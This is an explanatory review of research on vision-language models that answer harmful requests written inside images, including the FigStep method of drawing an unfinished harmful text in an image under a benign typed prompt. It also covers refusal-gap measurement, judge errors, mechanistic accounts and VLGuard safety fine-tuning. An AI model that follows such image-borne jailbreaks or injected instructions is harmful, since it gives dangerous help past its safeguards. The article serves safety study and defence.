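# Training vision-language models to refuse harmful requests written inside images

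## How a request in an image reaches the model, and how refusal is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images, such as photographs, charts or screenshots, as well as text, and writes a reply. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making illegal drugs. But the models can also read text in images, so a user can send the same request as a picture of the words. In 2023, researchers found that open models, whose weights anyone can download, often answered requests in images that they had refused as typed text. Developers and academics have since tried several kinds of further training to make models treat the two forms alike. To judge that training, readers need to know how an image enters a model and what researchers count as a refusal.

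### Image encoder, connector, language model

A language model works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. When a user types a request, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. A picture has no tokens to look up, so most vision-language models add two parts in front of the language model, as *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes. An image encoder, a separate network that has learned from pictures, turns the image into vectors. A connector then converts those into vectors that the language model can process. The connector can be as small as a single linear layer, as in MiniGPT-4, an early open model. The language model takes the converted image vectors and the typed tokens as one sequence and writes its reply.

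The number of image vectors depends on the size of the image and hardly at all on the text in it. Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent open model, turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 256 vectors and a 1,536-by-1,536-pixel image into 2,304, according to *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). A short sentence that would take about a dozen tokens if typed is therefore spread over a few hundred vectors, most of which encode blank background.

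Designs differ in which parts the developers train after joining them. MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector. LLaVA-1.5's developers froze the image encoder but trained both the connector and the language model. CogVLM's developers trained the connector and extra "visual expert" modules inside every layer of the language model. Some newer models are natively multimodal, meaning they were designed to process images from the start rather than adapted from a finished language model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models, six adapted from language models and four natively multimodal.

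Vision-language models usually learn to refuse through the training of their language model. Developers fine-tune the language model on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Many then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. In the early open models, all of this training used typed text and came before an image encoder was attached. Company policy determines what the model should refuse. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) has them follow users' instructions except in certain categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as is safe. A flat refusal is therefore only one acceptable outcome, which makes it harder to measure refusal by counting.

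### A user's request and a stranger's

A rendered-text request is one that a user sends as an image of text, usually with a neutral typed prompt. The typed prompt may be only a request to describe the image, as in the test set *DUAL-Bench* (2025). Because the typed prompt is harmless, a model that checks only that prompt has nothing to refuse.

Prompt injection can also involve text in an image, but that text comes from someone other than the user. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the indirect kind, where an attacker hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page, that the model later processes. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) covers AI agents that read screenshots, receipts and forms, any of which could carry planted text that steers the agent away from what its user wanted. The user is the victim in these cases, and a good response is to ignore the planted text and continue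 the task. That response doesn't work when the harmful request is the user's own, because the request is the task. Gong and colleagues describe the typed and pictured text as being in a "power struggle" in prompt injection, but working together in a rendered-text request.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition from 2024, quotes a default under which the model must treat instructions inside images as information, not commands. This default covers injected instructions, such as those planted in a receipt. It helps less when the user's typed prompt asks the model to act on whatever the image contains, because the authority then comes from the user.

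### The FigStep measurement

Later work starts from a measurement by Gong and colleagues, who took ten forbidden topics from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each, and checked all 500 by hand. They put each question to six open models from 2023 in two ways. In one, they typed the question. In the other, they rewrote it as an unfinished piece of text, drew that in black on a white background, and typed a harmless prompt asking the model to complete the text in the image. People read the replies and judged whether each contained what the question asked for.

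Typed, the questions succeeded 44.8% of the time on average. As pictures they succeeded 82.5% of the time.

The average hides large differences between models. The most informative result comes from the version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama-2-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained heavily to refuse. Its rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. MiniGPT-4's makers trained only the connector, so the language model was unchanged from Meta's release, and it still refused most typed questions. Another version of MiniGPT-4, built on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it already refused few typed questions. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its result deserves the least weight because it handled text without a picture badly and often replied that the image contained no such information. Gong and colleagues had to count those replies as harmless,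 but they are not refusals. Without CogVLM, the average rises from 52.1% to 81.6%, or about 30 points instead of 38.

The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. Three of the ten topics are legal, financial and health advice, with questions such as whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour. The Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 answered 67.3% of these when typed and 96.0% with pictures. On the other seven topics, the rate rose from 5.1% to 76.9%. The overall figure therefore understates the effect on the plainly dangerous topics, where the model had refused nearly every typed question.

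To find out which part of the method made it succeed, Gong and colleagues varied the image content and the typed text for 50 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that succeeded, so each question counts for two percentage points.

| What the model received | LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | MiniGPT-4 (Llama-2-Chat) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Recast text, typed | 16 | 28 | 0 |
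| Recast text and accompanying prompt, all typed | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Recast text as an image, nothing typed | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| Original question as an image, with a typed request to answer it | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Recast text as an image, accompanying prompt typed (FigStep) | 92 | 90 | 82 |

The cleanest comparison is between FigStep and the version with the full text typed, because the content is the same and only the place of the harmful words changes. Moving those words from typed text into an image raised the rate at which they got through from 60% to 92% for LLaVA and from 30% to 90% for MiniGPT-4. CogVLM's zero is weak evidence because the model has trouble with plain text.

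But the picture mostly failed without the accompanying prompt, and so did a picture of the original question with a plain typed request to answer it. On LLaVA that plain version never succeeded, though the same questions typed as ordinary text had succeeded 32% of the time. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers the trained refusal more easily than an invitation to finish a text does. They may be right, but the figures count only successes, so a model that could not tell what the user wanted would score as low as one that refused. The ablation does show that framing and modality worked together, and that the 38-point difference in the headline averages is not the effect of modality alone. Gong and colleagues also tried other fonts, handwriting, and two of OpenAI's closed models.

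### What the rates count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a judge, human or automatic, counts as answered. FigStep's figures are all of this kind. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the two need not add up to 100%, since a garbled or irrelevant reply belongs to neither. For the question of whether refusal carries over from text to images, the natural quantity is the refusal gap:

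refusal gap = refusal rate on typed harmful requests − refusal rate on the same requests as images

A gap of zero means the model refuses equally often in both forms. A positive gap means it refuses less often when the words are in an image.

Moving a typed request into a picture changes both where the words appear and whether the model receives an image at all. Zhang and colleagues isolated the second change by leaving the whole request in the typed text and attaching a blank white picture. The picture raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on a set of harmless questions about sensitive subjects from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. Plainly neutral instructions were hardly affected on three of the four commercial models. On Pixtral-12B, an open model, a blank picture had the opposite effect, raising the success rate of harmful requests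 from 48% to 81%. Any of these shifts would show up in a refusal gap even though the image contained no words.

The remedy is to compare the rendered request with a third condition, the typed request with a blank picture attached. Li and colleagues measured all three conditions for 472 harmful requests. Their neutral prompt asked about the activity in the picture. The table shows their refusal rates in per cent and the gap between the rendered request and each typed condition.

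| Model | Typed | Typed, blank image | Rendered | Gap | Gap against blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 | −0.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
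| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | −5.0 | −1.3 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 17.5 | 10.1 |

For most of these recent models the gap is only a few points, much smaller than FigStep's results suggest for 2023, though the comparison is loose because the prompts and questions differ. Adding a blank picture to the typed request matters most for the models with the largest gaps. Qwen3-VL-2B becomes stricter when any image is present, so its gap is 13 points measured against the typed request alone but 23 measured against the typed request with a blank picture. Much of GLM-4.1V's apparent gap comes from the mere presence of an image. Li and colleagues picked requests that models refuse consistently when typed, which keeps the refusal rates for typed requests high and probably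 widens the gaps a little.

A model could close its refusal gap by refusing every picture with writing in it, so evaluations also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *DUAL-Bench* tests models on both harmful instructions in images and harmless ones in the same format, such as a question about baking a cake. Li and colleagues instead paired harmless questions with pictures of unrelated harmful words. Their models refused between 11% and 60% of the time, compared with 1% to 6% for harmless questions with no picture. Some readers would call some of these refusals reasonable caution, because the images do contain harmful words.

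### Who decides what counts as an answer

String matching, the judge that needs the least compute, looks for stock phrases of refusal such as "I cannot". It misses refusals in unusual words and can also mistake helpful answers for refusals. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) measures over-refusal with a phrase list from an earlier benchmark. The list includes expressions like "self-care" and "harm reduction", so it counts some cautious but helpful answers as refusals, which makes the paper's over-refusal rates upper bounds. Li and colleagues used a list of 17 phrases as a first pass in part of their work, but GPT-4o labeled every reply for the refusal rates in the table above.

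Classifier judges, language models that label a reply as harmful or not, handle odd wording better, but their labels still differ from people's. Gong and colleagues ran the classifier from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, on replies they had also judged by hand. Under FigStep, the hand-judged rate was 92% for LLaVA, 90% for MiniGPT-4 and 82% for CogVLM, while the classifier's rates were 72%, 72% and 64%. For typed questions to LLaVA, the rates were 32% by hand and 18% by classifier. The classifier undercounted in every comparison. In one case it missed an outline for drafting a legal contract, which the annotators counted as a violation. Both methods show a rise for LLaVA when questions are rendered as images instead of typed (60 points by hand, 54 by classifier), but a hand-judged rate in one paper isn't comparable with a classifier's rate in another. In a more recent check on text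 models, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the HarmBench classifier matched human labels 82% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Automatic judges can also overcount harmful replies, sometimes badly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and people rated 5,205 of them harmless. Other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these replies. The results mean that judges are weakest on the borderline replies that attacks tend to produce. They may still be useful on ordinary replies, since the obvious refusals had already been filtered out of this set.

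An error that is the same everywhere would at least leave comparisons intact in direction. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what happens when it is not. If the true success rate is α, and a judge catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different success rates for them. Suppose both systems have a true success rate of 50%. If the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures on the first system, it will report 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, it will report 46%. Its accuracy is 80% on both. The same thing can happen within a single model if its replies to images read differently from its replies to typed text. Part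 of the measured gap between images and text then comes from the judge's errors.

The number of attempts per request also changes the measured success rate. Gong and colleagues sent each FigStep request five times and counted a success if any reply was harmful. If a model answers a request with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one answer in five tries is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A request that works one time in five therefore has a 67% chance of counting as a success. On LLaVA, FigStep's success rate was 82% with one attempt and 92% with five. On MiniGPT-4 and CogVLM, it was at most 60% with one attempt, but 90% and 82%, respectively, with five. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, which had found a 31% success rate with one try per prompt and no attack. With 50 tries per prompt at a very random sampling setting,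 they got 83%, though with a slightly different judge.

Counting a request as a success if any of several attempts works is a fair way to measure what a persistent user can get. Comparing typed and rendered requests this way is fair only if both get the same number of attempts. With an automatic judge, more attempts also mean more chances for a false positive. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on about 23% of requests over five independent attempts.

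## Why refusal learned on typed text can fail on the same words in an image

The Llama-2 version of MiniGPT-4 refused questions when they were typed but answered them when they were shown in images. It took enough meaning from the images to write relevant replies, but that meaning did not trigger a refusal.

Some researchers think that the vectors a model derives from an image differ too much from those it derives from text, so the layers that start a refusal don't react to them. Others think that visual training makes the language model lose part of what it learned about refusing. A more recent proposal is that refusal depends on a small set of components that respond to text, and that no comparable components exist for images. Many of the experiments behind these explanations used pictures of scenes or objects, such as guns, but models treat pictures of written words differently.

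### Misaligned hidden states

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which updates a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a refusal starts and compared the hidden states of text and images there.

They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They then gave the captions and the images separately to three open models, told them to describe the harmful content, and counted how often they avoided a harmful reply. For guns, LLaVA-1.6 avoided a harmful reply to 51.9% of the captions and 2.0% of the images, and Qwen-VL-Chat to 86.9% of the captions and 5.7% of the images. The rate for images was below 6% in every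 category on all three models.

To find where refusal starts, Xu and colleagues used the fact that a model's final step, which turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word, also gives usable results on earlier layers. If P_j(x) is the probability of word x computed from layer j, the change that layer j makes is

D_j(x) = log [ P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x) ]

The researchers marked the first layer at which an apology word such as "sorry" had the largest rise of any word in the vocabulary. Tokens draw information from other tokens through attention, and attention to the harmful words peaked in the same layers, which supported the result. Blocking attention to those words in five layers at a time reduced refusals most when the five included the marked layers. However, the researchers had instructed the models to apologise for harmful input, so the method locates where prompted refusals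 start, which may not be exactly where spontaneous ones do.

In the marked layers, the average hidden state of an image pointed in a rather different direction from that of its caption. Their similarity was well below the score that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, gave the same pairs, but this comparison is weak because the two models' similarity scores don't share a scale. Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding the caption's average hidden state to every hidden state of the image. Refusals rose, most of all when they did this in the marked layers. They concluded that poor alignment prevents the layers that start refusals from detecting the harm in an image, and they built a training method on that idea. But adding the caption's hidden state also gives those layers the harmful content in text form, so refusals might also rise in a model that aligns images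 well with text but hasn't learned to refuse harmful images.

None of these images contained a written request. The closest evidence for rendered text comes from Gong and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write harmless questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware to compare with the harmful ones in their FigStep test. They plotted the last layer's hidden state for each question on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as images. The groups stayed separate when the researchers typed the whole FigStep text, including the invitation to complete it, so the framing doesn't explain the overlap. CogVLM showed no separation in any format. The map can lose differences that exist in the full vectors, but the result fits the misalignment account for models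 of that period.

Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern, again mostly for scenes. *V-DEAL* (2026) measures how strongly harmful video triggers refusal inside six models. It computes a refusal direction at each layer ℓ from the average hidden state of refused samples and the average of other samples:

w_ℓ = (μ_refusal − μ_other) / ‖μ_refusal − μ_other‖

A hidden state's refusal score is its projection onto w_ℓ. Harmful videos paired with harmless questions usually scored lower than harmful questions in text.

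Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of an image received 2.98% of the attention to the image. This gap may partly reflect length, since an image has hundreds of tokens and a typed request may have a dozen, so any one part of an image would tend to get a smaller share. Their reading of 200 failed replies from Qwen3-VL-8B is more informative. In 37% of them, the model seemed to overlook the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but missed what it implied, for instance by naming a firearm and then explaining how to swap its components.

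The gap between image and text representations also varies with depth. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that in models that feed in image vectors alongside text tokens, the usual design, image hidden states move closer to text hidden states from layer to layer. In models that inject visual information separately at each layer, the two stay apart. This suggests that a model could read a request in an image but fail to refuse it because the content becomes text-like only after the layers that start refusals. That inference combines two sets of findings and still needs a test that tracks both the image hidden states and the start of refusal in the same model.

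### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, dispute the idea that models fail to perceive the harm. They point out that experiments that move the harm into a picture also change the typed wording, so either change could explain the failure to refuse. Pictures of scenes can also show a bomb easily but not fraud or a privacy violation, and a model that misunderstands an ambiguous picture hasn't necessarily lost its ability to refuse.

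The researchers left the harmful request in the typed prompt and added an image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank image raised the attack success rate by 28.13% on one test set. They then sorted the model's hidden states into three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that it refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Simple classifiers could tell the three apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers, whereas the answered requests should have overlapped with the harmless ones if the model had mistaken them for harmless. Many of the harmful answers also included warnings about danger or illegality.

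Wei and colleagues conclude that the image pushes the hidden state out of the region where refusals happen. To measure the push, they take the direction d from the average refused request to the average answered one and compute

s = (h_with image − h_without image) · d

The value of s was larger for requests the model answered than for requests it refused, and it stayed near zero for harmless inputs. Some of the difference between answered and refused requests is expected, because the researchers used such requests from one of the test sets to define d, but the difference also appeared in other test sets and under other attacks.

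This account explains how a model can write a warning and then help anyway. It is less clear how much the account explains about rendered text, because the main experiments kept the harmful words in the typed prompt, where the text-trained refusal could respond to them directly. Warnings and larger shifts did also appear when only the image carried the harm. But the three models tested, LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat, are all from an older generation. Images also don't push every model towards answering. The blank picture that made Pixtral-12B more compliant in the tests by Zhang and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse more.

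### Forgetting during visual training

Most developers retrain the language model when they attach an image encoder, and that retraining may erase some of what the model learned about refusing. If so, the model should also refuse fewer harmful typed requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by giving language models the same typed text, without any image, before and after visual training.

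Zong and colleagues also looked for a cause in the training data. A safety classifier flagged 247 harmful samples in LLaVA's training set, including sexual material, derogatory comments about religions and prompts designed to defeat refusals. The researchers removed these samples and trained the models again. The table shows the percentage of harmful typed requests that each model answered without a refusal phrase, for two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and for Vicuna, the language model they were built on. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful instructions, and the XSTest column uses that benchmark's 200 unsafe questions.

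| Model | AdvBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.28 | 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6.45 | 26.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, cleaned data | 5.77 | 22.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.12 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, cleaned data | 1.73 | 6.5 |

Visual training weakened refusal in every comparison, and cleaning the data restored part of it. For the 7B model, cleaning undid roughly a quarter of the damage on XSTest and a fifth on AdvBench. The 13B model recovered most of its XSTest performance, leaving a gap of two questions out of 200 between it and Vicuna. The trained models also accepted more of XSTest's harmless questions, such as how to "shoot a photo", which suggests a general bias towards compliance.

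Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found much heavier forgetting. They removed unsafe text and images from LLaVA's data, then used the rest to turn Llama-2-Chat 7B into a vision-language model. Its average attack success rate on typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. Most of that average comes from a test set of requests written to evade refusal, where the rate rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On a set of plainer requests, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. The visual training did most of this damage without any harmful examples that the filters could detect.

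Xu and colleagues saw almost no forgetting. LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.9% of the gun captions, and its underlying language model refused 52.5%. The figures were similarly close in most other comparisons. They tested different models and asked them to describe captions instead of carrying out requests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. The results suggest that forgetting depends a good deal on the training recipe and the test.

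Forgetting can't fully explain why refusal fails on rendered text. FigStep worked on MiniGPT-4 even though its language model's weights never changed. In models that did forget, putting the request in an image weakens refusal further. Zong and colleagues measured a 90.4% attack success rate on the 7B LLaVA-1.5 with FigStep, against 6.45% with typed AdvBench requests. That comparison overstates the image's effect because the requests differ. Gong and colleagues tested the same model on the same questions in both forms, and the attack succeeded on 57.4% of the typed questions and 84.0% of the image versions, counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked.

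In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, protecting what a language model had learned from text didn't give it much ability to refuse harmful requests in images. Earlier work on text models had identified layers 6 to 14 as especially important for refusing, and visual training changed the hidden states in those layers considerably. When Lee and colleagues froze those layers during visual training, the model kept more of its refusal on typed requests but improved only modestly on images.

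### Text neurons and visual neurons

In an August 2026 study of ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, Li and colleagues asked whether refusals of harmful text and harmful images depend on the same parts of the language model. They searched for neurons that cause refusals, defining a neuron as a single number that the model computes at one position in one layer.

Li and colleagues began their search for text neurons with 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests. They kept the harmful requests that a model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, then used a simple classifier to find neurons whose activity differed between the two. This cut roughly a million candidates to about 2,000 in each model. A neuron can be active during refusal without causing it, so the researchers tested up to 500 of the top candidates by replacing each neuron's value with its average on harmless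 requests. They kept a neuron if this made the reply less likely to start with a refusal word, and if the effect was clearly larger than that of the same change to control neurons. Other neurons can take over when the first ones stop working, so they silenced all the neurons found so far and searched again, for up to three rounds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

The models had between 48 and 130 such neurons, with an average of 88, or about 0.01% of the total. Silencing them reduced refusal of directly typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, while scores on a general knowledge test moved by no more than 0.3 points in the seven models tested. The drop in refusal varied widely, from 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B to only 8 in Qwen3.5-9B. In Qwen3.5-9B and its "thinking" variant, which reasons before it replies, silencing the neurons mostly removed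 stock refusal phrases from replies to typed requests without changing the decision to refuse, so the neurons found in these two models are a poor guide to how they decide.

Li and colleagues then ran the same search on 2,417 harmful pictures, mostly real photographs, with a neutral typed prompt. They found between zero and nine neurons per model, even though they searched more types of component. Gemma-4-31B had none, although it refused over 90% of the pictures. GLM-4.1V also had none, but it refused so few pictures that there was little to find. Silencing the visual neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection. On a separate set, refusal changed by at most 6.3 points and sometimes rose. The neurons probably respond to features of the first collection, 82.5% of which came from one dataset.

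Silencing the text neurons also reduced refusals of harmful pictures under the neutral prompt, by 20 points on average. Silencing the visual neurons in the same setting changed the refusal rate by between −7 and +24 points. Refusals of pictures therefore seem to depend partly on neurons that the researchers found using text alone.

Refusal might also depend on combinations of neurons, which a search of single neurons would miss. Li and colleagues therefore computed the directions in hidden-state space that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and removed the first k of them from each hidden state h:

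h′ = h − Σ (h · v_i) v_i, for i = 1 to k

Five directions gave nearly all of the measured effect for text, but for images the effect kept growing up to at least 50 directions. The researchers therefore describe text refusal as concentrated and visual refusal as diffuse.

The evidence that refusal is concentrated in fewer directions for text than for images is uneven. On Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by 7, so most text refusal survived. For images, removing five directions lowered refusal by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 53. But removing random directions lowered it by 11 and 25 points, which accounts for most of the increase from 33 to 53. GLM-4.1V gives better evidence for concentration in text, since removing five directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing 50 lowered it by 52. However, it refused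 too few images to allow a comparison. The neuron counts support a difference between text and images more firmly than the direction counts do.

The pattern appeared both in models adapted from language models and in those designed for images from the start. All the interventions took place inside the language model, so they do not show what the image encoder and connector contribute.

### Pictures of scenes and pictures of words

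The visual neuron search and the work of Xu and colleagues both used pictures of scenes. Whether the search's results apply to a picture of written words depends on what a model does after reading the words. Li and colleagues tested this by giving the models the same harmful requests in several forms.

They started with 1,873 requests from two safety benchmarks, kept the 992 that passed a quality check, and then kept the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused when typed. They tested each request under eight image conditions: no image, a blank one, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful scene, and the request itself in plain type, handwriting or poster style. They paired each condition with three kinds of typed prompt (the harmful request, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral prompt about the activity in the picture), which gave 24 versions of each request and about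 11,300 tests per model.

When the harmful request was typed, the image made little difference to most models, and five of the ten refused over 90% of the time in all eight conditions. The neutral prompt is more informative because the harm is only in the image. The table compares refusal rates (%) for harmful scenes under that prompt with those for typed requests and plain rendered text.

| Model | Typed request | Rendered text | Harmful scene |
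|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

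All ten models refused rendered text more often than harmful scenes. On average, they refused 93% of typed requests, 88% of rendered ones and 65% of scenes. If refusal failed because a request was in an image, the models should refuse rendered text and scenes at similar rates. Li and colleagues think the models read the rendered words, which then activate the same refusal pathway as typed text, while a scene activates that pathway less.

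Ambiguity is a simpler cause of some of the difference. A written request states exactly what the user wants, but a scene may not, a problem Wei and colleagues point out. A model shown a scene could reasonably reply by listing the steps of some harmless activity in it. The low figures for scenes therefore exaggerate how badly the models judge harm in images, though this doesn't affect the close match between the typed and rendered columns.

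Tests that paired the pictures with an unrelated harmless question also suggest that the words reach the refusal pathway. Eight of the ten models refused this question more often when the picture showed harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, refused 54.5% of the time with words and 24.8% with scenes. The two exceptions, both Qwen3.5 models, refused about 11% of the time with words and 17.5% with scenes. But they refused at least 94% of the same pictured requests when the prompt pointed to the image, so their refusals seem to depend more on whether the user is asking about the words.

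The evidence for the reading explanation is mostly refusal rates, because the main ablations by Li and colleagues paired the neutral prompt with harmful scenes rather than rendered requests. A more direct test would disable the text neurons while a model reads a rendered request under that prompt.

### Older and newer models

Misalignment is the best-supported explanation for why the open models of 2023 failed to refuse harmful requests written in images. The models could read the words well enough to answer, but their hidden states for harmful and harmless questions shown as images overlapped. Refusal failed even in MiniGPT-4, whose language model was unchanged, so forgetting can't explain every failure. Forgetting did weaken refusal further in models such as LLaVA-1.5, whose language model was changed by visual training.

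The 2026 models' results on rendered text fit the shared text pathway better. The three 2026 models in the table, Gemma-4-31B and the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B, refused 94% to 100% of the rendered requests. The lack of a localised visual mechanism matters more for how they handle scenes. The clearest example is the thinking version of Qwen3.5, which refused only half of the harmful scenes. Some 2025 models, such as GLM-4.1V and Qwen2.5-VL, fall in between, with refusal gaps of more than 10 points.

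Li and colleagues used requests that most of the models already refused when typed, and attacks succeeded more often in other tests. Xiao and colleagues report a FigStep success rate of 28.6% against Qwen3-VL-8B and 20.2% against Qwen3-VL-32B, although both models refused at least 95% of the rendered requests in the table. Part of the difference may arise because FigStep prompts the model to complete a text. Its three advice topics may also contribute, since FigStep could have a success rate as high as 30% against a model that answered every question on those topics and refused all the others.

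Models are also far less likely to reason step by step when a task arrives as an image of text, according to *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), which identifies this as the main reason they do worse on such tasks. If the same thing happens with harmful requests, a model could read one correctly and still reason about it less carefully than if it were typed.

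## Fine-tuning on image-and-text safety data

Early open models were trained to refuse only typed requests, so researchers began fine-tuning them on safety data that included images. Each training example combines an image, a typed instruction and the desired reply. This fine-tuning cut the FigStep attack's success rate on several models from over 90% to zero. But the training images contain few written requests, and some of the trained models also refused many more harmless questions.

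### How supervised fine-tuning works

A harmful example might pair a hateful meme and an instruction about it with a refusal. A harmless one pairs an ordinary picture and question with a normal answer. The model receives the image and the instruction, and predicts the desired reply one token at a time. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | image, instruction, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where θ stands for the model's weights and y_t is the t-th token of the desired reply. If the model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 2%, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1. Each update changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss over a batch of examples.

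The loss formula is the same for harmful and harmless examples, and no term in it measures harm. The model learns which inputs to refuse only from the examples. If nearly all of the examples end in a refusal, a model that refuses everything gets a low loss, so the data need enough ordinary answers to give such a model a high loss.

Developers also choose which weights to update. Zong and colleagues kept LLaVA-1.5's image encoder frozen and either updated all of the language model's weights or used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and needs fewer computing resources. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained only the image encoder. *HoliSafe* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained the encoder, the connector, LoRA matrices in the language model, and a small added classifier that labels the type of harm in the image.

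Safety examples can be added to the original visual training data or used in a second round of training afterwards. Adding them to the original data means repeating the visual training, while a second round starts from the finished model and takes much less compute.

### VLGuard

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, the first publicly available safety training set for vision-language models, from 2,000 existing images. They took 900 from a collection of Flickr photos labelled private or public, and 300 from a set showing harmful objects such as weapons and cigarettes. The other 800 were 500 hateful memes, 100 political memes and 200 clickbait or deceptive advertisements.

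GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions and replies. For each image it judged harmful, it wrote one instruction about the image and a refusal that explained the problem. For each image it judged harmless, it wrote an ordinary question with an answer, and a question that OpenAI's usage policy forbids with a refusal. One of the harmful images offers a cure for ringing in the ears. The typed instruction is to follow the medical advice in the picture, and the reply is a refusal that recommends a qualified professional. This example closely resembles a rendered-text request, because the typed words only refer to the picture's contents.

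The paper's text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images, but one of its tables swaps the two numbers. Either way, there are about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, and exactly 2,000 of them are refusals because each image has one refusal.

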